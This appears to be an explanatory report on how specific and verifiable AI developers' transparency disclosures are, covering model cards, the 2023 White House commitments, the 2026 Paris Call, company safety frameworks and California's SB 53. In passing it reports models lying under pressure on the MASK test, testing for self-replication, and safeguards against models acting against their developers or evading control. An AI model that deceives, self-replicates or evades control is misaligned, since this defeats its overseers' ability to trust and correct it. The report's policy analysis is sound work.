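# Why transparency about generative AI models is hard to make concrete and verifiable

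## What model transparency is and what makes a disclosure verifiable

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or other material after learning patterns from a very large number of examples. Its developer is the company or group that trains it and releases it or offers access to it. Model transparency means that the developer tells outsiders how it built the model, what the model can do and what happens once people use it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of a ranking of developers by what they publish, distinguishes this from research that tries to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

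Developers already publish a lot, sometimes hundreds of pages about a single model. But many of their statements are so general that no fact could contradict them, and many others rest on evidence that only the developer has. Knowing how developers make a model makes the reasons easier to follow.

### From data to product

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe six stages, which overlap in practice.

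The developer first gathers data such as text, pictures and recordings, much of it from the internet, then removes duplicates and filters out some of the harmful material. At this point it could name its largest sources and publish the terms on which it licensed them, along with what it paid the people who wrote or labelled examples. It could also name its crawler, the program that copies web pages, and explain how a website can opt out.

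The next stage is pre-training. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer could disclose the amount of computation, the hardware, the energy and the cost. Some developers let anyone download the final weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Outsiders can then run and test the model, but they still have no list of the documents it was trained on.

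In post-training, the developer refines this base model. It may train the model on examples of good answers, or reward answers that human raters approve or that pass automatic checks. A developer could disclose which abilities it trained for at this stage, which safeguards it trained in, and whether the model learned from another model's outputs.

The developer then builds a product around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A statement that is true of the model may be false of the product, and the reverse. Anthropic provided an example in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, although Fable has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Results from testing which tasks Mythos will help with may therefore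 not apply to Fable.

The last two stages are release and the monitoring that follows. The facts to disclose at these stages concern how the model is used: how many people use it and in which countries, what misuse the developer has found, and how often the developer enforces its own rules.

Researchers usually sort information about a model into three groups. "Upstream" covers the resources that go into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. "Model" covers its properties, test results, safeguards and how it is released. "Downstream" covers its use and effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers these groups with 100 questions: 34 upstream, 30 about the model and 36 downstream. Some are easy to answer ("Is the compute provider disclosed?"). Others would take real work, such as whether the developer has measured train-test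 overlap, the presence of test questions in the training data, which can inflate test scores. Outsiders can learn the least about upstream matters, because companies choose training data internally and leave few public traces, while anyone with an account can try out a product.

### Model cards and system cards

The usual form for these disclosures, the model card, comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018). The paper proposed that every released machine learning model come with a record of one or two pages giving its intended uses, the uses to avoid, the data behind the tests, and results broken down by group, such as age, sex and skin type. It was a response to errors that people were discovering only after companies had put models to use. Joy Buolamwini, for example, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and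 her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The proposal was meant for narrow models, and the paper's two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

The proposal was much less demanding about training data. Mitchell and colleagues noted that this part "may not be possible to provide in practice" and asked in that case for a minimum, such as how various factors are distributed in the data. They added that the card did not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques. The model card therefore let developers withhold details about training data from the start, years before the lawsuits over what chatbots were trained on.

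Developers of large generative models now mostly publish a "system card", a related kind of document that also covers the safeguards and the product around the model. System cards used to be short, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and its predecessor for Fable 5 had 319, according to the blogger Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The great majority of the added pages cover tests. Anthropic describes the training data for its newest models in one paragraph. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its data in a single sentence of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly "to reduce personal information".

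The older, narrower kind of card still exists, and it can be very informative. In November 2026 OpenAI published one for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*, praised it for including evaluation details, in a field where platforms had depended on a very few opaque classifiers. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the 2018 model card proposal, co-wrote the paper. The card can be this informative partly because a classifier has one task and its developer can report how often it fails, while a general chatbot has no comparable number.

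### Three questions to put to a disclosure

Page counts are a poor guide, then. A better way to judge a disclosure is to take its statements one at a time and ask:

1. Could the statement be false? If some observable fact would contradict it, the statement is specific.
2. Can someone other than the developer inspect or test the evidence? If so, a specific statement is also verifiable.
3. Does anything follow if it turns out to be false? The developer might have to publish a correction, pay a fine or give up a contract.

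*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, supports the demand for outside evidence. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information to clear standards and others have robust means of checking safety claims independently. The question about consequences addresses an older criticism of transparency. As *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* summarises it, organisations often continue bad practices that everybody can see unless the public or a government puts pressure on them, and some use a show of openness to deflect scrutiny.

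Take two invented statements about personal data. A developer might write:

> We take steps to reduce personal information in our training data.

Or it might write:

> On 3 March 2026, before pre-training began, we ran version 2.1 of the Sieve filter over all the text in our training data. It deleted 41 million e-mail addresses and phone numbers. The audit firm Hale & Marsh can read the complete log and publish what it finds.

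The vaguer statement is hard to prove false, because even a developer that had deleted only one phone number could defend it. It also identifies no evidence to check. Since nobody can show that it is wrong, a penalty for false statements would never apply.

The statement about Sieve would be false if the log showed a different date, an older version of the filter, a folder that the filter skipped, or nine million deletions instead of the 41 million the developer claimed. A named outside auditor could notice any of these discrepancies. The consequences are less certain because they depend on things outside the statement: whether the auditor uses its right to publish, whether customers care, and whether a regulator has power over false claims.

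Even so, the Sieve statement doesn't show how much personal data is left. The filter could have made 41 million deletions and still missed 400 million pieces of personal data. Estimating what remains requires an error rate measured on a hand-checked sample. The auditor also has to assume that the developer later trained on the same data the log describes, because the log alone cannot establish that.

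Real disclosures fall between these two. In the public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content that EU law requires, OpenAI mentions "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", which is hardly more specific than the invented vague sentence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), OpenAI released an open-weight model called Privacy Filter in April 2026, and anyone can download it and count the personal data it misses. But the sentence in the summary does not identify the filter OpenAI used on Astra's data, so nobody could use that count to judge how well OpenAI cleaned the data.

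Anthropic makes both sorts of statement, checkable and uncheckable, in one paragraph. It says it trained its September models on a "proprietary mix" of public web data, other datasets and synthetic data, little of which an outsider can check. But it also says that its crawler is called ClaudeBot and follows the instructions in robots.txt, the file that lists what a website allows crawlers to copy. Anyone who runs a website can compare that claim with their own server's records, without relying on Anthropic. If ClaudeBot has fetched pages that the file put off limits, the claim is false. The records can't show whether Anthropic got copies of the same pages in a dataset from someone else.

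Specific statements also let developers discover and correct their errors, whereas a phrase like "diverse datasets" is too vague to be shown wrong. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The change log records the revision.

### Why a concrete statement may be missing

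The simplest explanation for a developer's vagueness is that it is unwilling to say more. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used and what safety problems arose, but keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property, their lead over competitors and the security of the model. Privacy can be another, since publishing a whole dataset would expose any personal details in it. But silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. One sign of unwillingness is that a competitor has published the same kind of information. In the 2023 edition of the index, 82 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one developer, but no single developer satisfied more than 54. Much of the information that individual developers left out was therefore possible for at least one other developer to disclose.

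In other cases the developer does not know. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a new model will do, trace a given output back to its causes, or estimate the chance of a particular harmful behaviour. For example, Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. However, the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and had apparently become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Ordering the company to state how manipulative the model is would not have produced a better answer. Developers may also not know what is in their training data, because filters make errors and the datasets are far too large for anyone to read.

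A developer may also know the answer to a question about its model but be unable to prove it. Suppose a novelist asks whether her book is in the training data, and the developer truthfully says no. To convince her, the developer would have to show her the entire dataset, including material it has no right to share, and she would still have to trust that the model was trained on that dataset. The direct check would be to retrain the model on that data and compare the results. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out independent replication for nearly everyone.

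Outsiders can't easily tell these three situations apart, and a developer that doesn't want to answer can always claim not to know. But the situations need different remedies. A law can force an unwilling company to disclose information, but it can't supply missing science. A company that can't prove its claims needs an inspector whom others trust, or a technical method that reduces the need for trust.

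### Who wants the information

Rights holders such as authors, publishers and artists want to know whether a developer used their work. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, says California's and the EU's training data laws are meant to let them, along with privacy advocates and critical researchers, check whether a company has respected their interests. Researchers need enough detail to repeat a test or trace a bias to its source. Regulators have to decide whether a company has obeyed the law, and can sometimes read trade secrets in confidence. A novelist learns nothing from an audit log that only a regulator may open, which is why Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask whom a company is publishing for and which decisions the information should inform.

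Ordinary users mostly want to know whether they can rely on an answer and what happens to their own data. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or build products on it, and 56 policymakers. Accuracy and privacy were the top priorities in every group. Only 29% of the users had heard of system cards or used one, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policymakers. Respondents came from an online panel and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold for the general public, but the gap between users and the other two groups is very wide. Of all 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available for the AI tool they had in mind, and 112 could not say whether information about its training data was.

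## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary promises to the United States government about how they would develop generative AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the promises. The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

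### What the companies promised

The companies said they would:

1. red-team their models, meaning that staff and outside experts try to make a model misbehave before the public gets it;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own employees;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
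6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. prioritise research on risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments are fairly definite. The red-teaming promise lists the areas to cover, including weapons, hacking and whether a model can copy itself. Others leave nearly everything to the company. Companies promise to keep model weights in an "appropriately secure environment", work with governments "as appropriate", and publish tests of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They also "commit generally to" protecting children and advancing privacy, and it is hard to think of a fact that would prove a company had broken that promise.

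The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, added more qualifications. Red-teamers had to cover the listed areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The forum for sharing information would operate in line with the companies' "contractual obligations", which come from contracts the companies write themselves.

Both texts also limit which models are covered. The July promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company behind the frontier could therefore release a new model without having to report on it. The September text instead compared new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so a smaller company's model was covered if it exceeded that company's own best. A cheaper, weaker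 model was still exempt, however many people used it.

Neither text specifies how to measure "overall more powerful", or whether "current" refers to the day a company signed or the day it releases a model. If "current" means the day of release, a company that keeps its strongest model in-house could sell a weaker one to the public without having to report on it.

### Turning a promise into a score

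The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven per commitment, and scored all 16 companies on each indicator. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as policies, blog posts and model cards, and excluded leaks and journalism.

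The promise on weights became three indicators. This is how three of the companies did:

| Wording of the promise | What earned a point | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" | Security controls specifically for weights; general cloud security was not enough | Yes: secure research environments that protect weights | Yes: controls that involve two parties, and other measures to protect weights | No: nothing specific to the weights of its Llama models |
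| Run a "robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | No: no evidence | Yes: a company policy indicates that one exists | No: an intention, without evidence that Meta had acted on it |
| Limit access "to those whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to weights; limits on data or code were not enough | Yes: an internal service controls who can reach the weights | No: access tools, but not specifically for weights | No: an intention only |
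| Score | | 67% | 67% | 0% |

The scorers did not take the words "robust" and "appropriately" into account. They could see whether a company described a programme but could not judge how good it was, so a weak programme and an excellent one earn the same point. They were strict in another respect, and Inflection, which had written that it restricted access to its data and code, got no credit because it had not mentioned weights.

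Meta's zero is also less damning than it looks, because the scorers assessed Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. The promise concerns "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta had nothing left to protect once it released the model's weights.

Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%; two people answering at random would have agreed on about half. The whole team then settled the disagreements. The researchers name the ambiguity of the promises as a core source of disagreement, even after they broke the promises into small pieces.

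### The results

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 53.3% in the conference version of the study. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The July 2023 signers scored 69.0% on average and the September signers 44.6%. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since every company had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. If so, some of the high scores may reflect things these companies would have done anyway.

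The average includes some generous and some harsh marking. Companies scored 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make neither and received the points by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points that way.

The marking was harsher on rewards for reporting flaws, where the average was 34%. The White House text lets companies either set up a new reward scheme or add AI to an existing "bug bounty", a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The scorers made each option a separate indicator, so Adobe, which took the second option, scored 50%. If either option had earned full marks, the average across companies would have been 50%.

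Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study's abstract reports an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Palantir is one of the 11, but the scorers gave it full marks by default in the detailed tables because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. That raises the average to 22.9% and leaves ten zeros. Excluding Palantir gives an average of about 18%. No company showed evidence for all three parts of the commitment.

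### What a zero means, and what a point means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept that part of its promise. It doesn't prove that the company did nothing. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for internal red-teaming because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept them in full and still scored zero.

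The sixth promise is an exception because it commits companies to publishing reports, so a missing report comes much closer to a broken promise. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five published safety evaluations that met the scorers' standard, which required tests for severe dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons. A company that fell short could still argue that publishing the results would have been irresponsible or that its model was outside the promise's scope.

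Earning a point doesn't prove that a company kept its commitment either, because the evidence is the company's own account, and outsiders usually can't inspect what it describes. OpenAI's statement that an internal service controls access to its weights is specific, but readers can't check it. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, but Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse.

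An earlier check by journalists shows how differently the same promise can be read. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points because, they wrote, it had expanded the programme to include model issues. The OpenAI document they cite is from 2023 and predates Transformer's article, so a later policy change doesn't explain the conflict. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that the wording was loose enough that a company could arguably keep the promise with a bounty that excluded many of its models' problems.

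The two checks do agree about self-replication, which is explicitly named in the promises. Transformer found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that either did. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

### The security argument against disclosure

A company has good reason to say little about how it guards its weights, because a detailed description of its security measures would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, writing that full transparency "could undermine that very security". Companies may also lack the right to publish information they have shared with a government or another company.

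They reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, and knowing this would do very little to help someone steal the weights. Security is a strong reason not to publish how a safeguard works, but a weak reason not to disclose that it exists.

But disclosing that a safeguard exists doesn't make the statement verifiable. An auditor could verify it by inspecting the safeguards in confidence and publishing only whether they exist and whether they meet a named standard. However, the inspection would give one more person knowledge of how the defences work, and it couldn't show that the safeguards were still running months later. These drawbacks are reasons to choose the auditor carefully and repeat the inspection, but they hardly justify refusing to disclose whether an insider programme exists.

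### How to write a better promise

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments.

- **Be precise.** A commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. The promise on insider threats could have named the staff the programme must cover and the date by which it must be running.
- **Fit the promise to the company.** It makes little sense to ask a company that mostly doesn't develop models to guard model weights. A separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on sexual images made without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.
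- **Let the public check.** Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each promise. This should also help to show whether they changed anything because of it.

Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. The researchers praise the page but say it does not settle whether Anthropic has met those commitments. Companies can judge their own conduct leniently. Meta, for example, counted publicly releasing material about its models as "information sharing", whereas the scorers counted only non-public information shared with other companies or governments.

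Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. A company may also sign a loose text when it would refuse a strict one. These are reasons to start with loose promises, but they get weaker as the years pass. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer in the first year that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

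### The Paris Call of 2026

Governments have continued to obtain promises from companies. In 2024 companies agreed in Seoul to write safety frameworks, which are their own policies on dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 AI and technology firms signed an accord that was only "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

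The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies signed at first. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, which had also signed the White House commitments. Google and Meta, which had signed in 2023, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China. The declaration remained open to new signatures, and the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, including the new signatories Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

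The Paris text is weaker on outside testing than the 2023 commitments. In 2023 the companies promised external red-teaming for every major release within scope. In Paris, developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Because the promise is limited to what is consistent with existing practices, a developer that has never allowed outside testing could argue that it already complies.

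The wording on disclosure is also less detailed. Developers will disclose "capabilities, limitations, and known risks", whereas the 2023 text also listed what a report should contain, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

The Paris text improves on the White House commitments in other ways. It has no clause exempting models weaker than a company's best, although it does not define the "frontier models" it covers. It gives governments and developers separate duties, much as Wang and colleagues recommended. Developers promised to have a way to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, and an inspector could test whether it exists. The signers also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare models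 in a way the 2023 promises did not provide for.

But the text doesn't specify a format or set a date, and it lets the signers alone decide which findings are sensitive. The signers also didn't agree on any limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Overall, the drafting has improved in coverage but hardly at all in precision, and precision was the first thing Wang and colleagues asked for.

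The published copies of the declaration differ on whether verification is urgent. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results. The French government's copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch copy also list verification.

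## Companies' safety frameworks and the laws that now require them

A safety framework is a company's written plan for what it will do if its models become dangerous. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

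The frameworks are more specific than the 2023 pledges because they link particular findings about a model to particular responses. California can also fine the largest developers for not following their own frameworks.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks go through the same steps. For biological weapons they look like this:

1. The company describes how its model could contribute to a disaster, for instance by coaching a science graduate through making a known pathogen.
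2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that becomes a serious danger.
3. It tests the model. The testers have to try hard to get the model's best performance, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some hinder misuse, such as filters that block answers about pathogens. Others protect the weights, since a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters.
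5. If the safeguards fall short, the company delays the release or stops developing the model.

METR found safeguards on release in all twelve frameworks but capability thresholds in only nine. Nine had a condition for halting a release and eight had one for halting development; Cohere's had neither. Only seven dealt with getting the model's best performance in tests. These counts don't measure how firmly each element binds the company. Several companies have also rewritten their frameworks since.

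### One threshold in four companies' words

The differences are easiest to see in a single risk, so the table compares what four companies now write about help with chemical and biological weapons. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the June 2026 framework of xAI (2026), which makes the chatbot Grok.

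| Company | Threshold | Safeguard | Halting condition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", plus access controls, bug bounties and security measures | None for this threshold | Whether its risk reports appear on schedule; whether the filters resist attack |
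| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that lets them create known threats | "Appropriate safety mitigations" | No release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" | Whether it publishes test results at launch and logs changes to the framework |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Measures that Google chooses for each case, with a written safety argument | No outside release until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk | Whether the released model refuses dangerous requests |
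| xAI | None stated | Training to refuse, standing instructions to the model, and filters | No release unless xAI determines that the risks are acceptable | Whether Grok refuses dangerous requests |

OpenAI's threshold comes closest to describing an experiment. Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another group only the tools available in 2021, then compare how far each gets on a harmless stand-in task. But OpenAI does not say how large a difference would be "meaningful", and it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment".

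Google's threshold depends on "reference scenarios" that the company does not describe alongside the threshold. Google also does not name the body that has to accept the remaining risk. If a competitor's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the April changes but calls the section on governance thin.

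xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's framework, where it refers to tiers set out a page or two later. xAI's framework has no such tiers. The company may keep them in a document that only regulators see, but a reader of the public text cannot tell what would count as crossing one.

Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies. In all other cases, it says it "would strongly consider pausing".

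An outsider can therefore check a company's published documents and some of the model's behaviour. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, so a missing report would be obvious. Anyone with an account can see whether Grok refuses a clearly dangerous request, though it might still answer the same request worded differently. But the company relies on internal evidence and judgment for the central decisions, which are whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) made a similar complaint about earlier versions of the frameworks, writing that Anthropic described safeguards as broad outcomes, without measurable protocols, and that OpenAI gave only illustrative examples.

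### How the promises changed

**Anthropic** made the strongest promise and later withdrew it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

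Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the promise is that if one careful company stops alone, the world may become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the promise before it ever had to stop under it.

Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In a review of the framework's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The October 2024 version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed a rule that automatically required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic had come to believe that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not call for stronger safeguards.

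Anthropic now promises less about when it will stop, but version 3.0 added duties that outsiders can check. Besides the regular risk reports, the company has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and say whether it has met them. Since July 2026, it has also had to disclose every redaction in a public risk report.

In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy it keeps alongside the Frontier Governance Framework. The company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate precautions, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

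In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the revised text meant. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, and critics read the text as requiring such a model to have safeguards against acting against its developer's wishes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that OpenAI defended itself by calling the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler read the text and found no ambiguity. No independent body could settle the dispute before the model shipped.

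**Google** had a similar dispute that month over when it has to test again. Its framework at the time called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that Google had run additional tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. The current framework requires new evaluations after a jump in performance only if Google believes the jump could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

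**xAI** had the most precise limits of the four, and it no longer has them. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI kept private.
- It had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

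The limit on lying was lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, but it was specific, and outsiders could run the test themselves because MASK is public. According to Gallagher, xAI adopted the limit in August 2025 and a week later released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose score of 71.9% exceeded it. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The June 2026 framework contains neither limit and does not explain their removal. In it, xAI says only that it "may utilize" benchmarks for weapons risks, without naming any.

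### Immature science or useful discretion

The companies' main defence is that nobody yet knows how to write a good threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls setting and evaluating thresholds for biological risks "challenging". Anthropic's attempts to define a threshold for AI research support this defence.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described models that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant progress. In July it addressed a further case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that such a model would not cross the threshold. It says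 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", even though it is one of the most carefully defined in any framework.

A firm promise can also bias a company's judgment about whether its models have crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant a ruinous delay. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to the pressure, but the tests leave room to do so. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

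Critics see the same facts as evidence that companies will drop any promise that becomes expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, arguing that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that interfered with returns. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a partly commercial explanation when he told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

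Both explanations are partly right, but they cover different kinds of vagueness. Immature science is a good excuse for a vague threshold, but it doesn't explain why Google doesn't name the body that approves a release, since Google knows which body that is. It also doesn't explain why xAI deleted a limit on MASK, a test that anyone can run. If xAI had decided that MASK was a poor test, it could have said so and proposed another.

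The frameworks have had some effect on companies' behavior. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI attached stronger safeguards to the release, though by then it was already rewriting the framework. The new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

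### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It succeeds SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom convened a working group after the veto, and the group later recommended "trust but verify".

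The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

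The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

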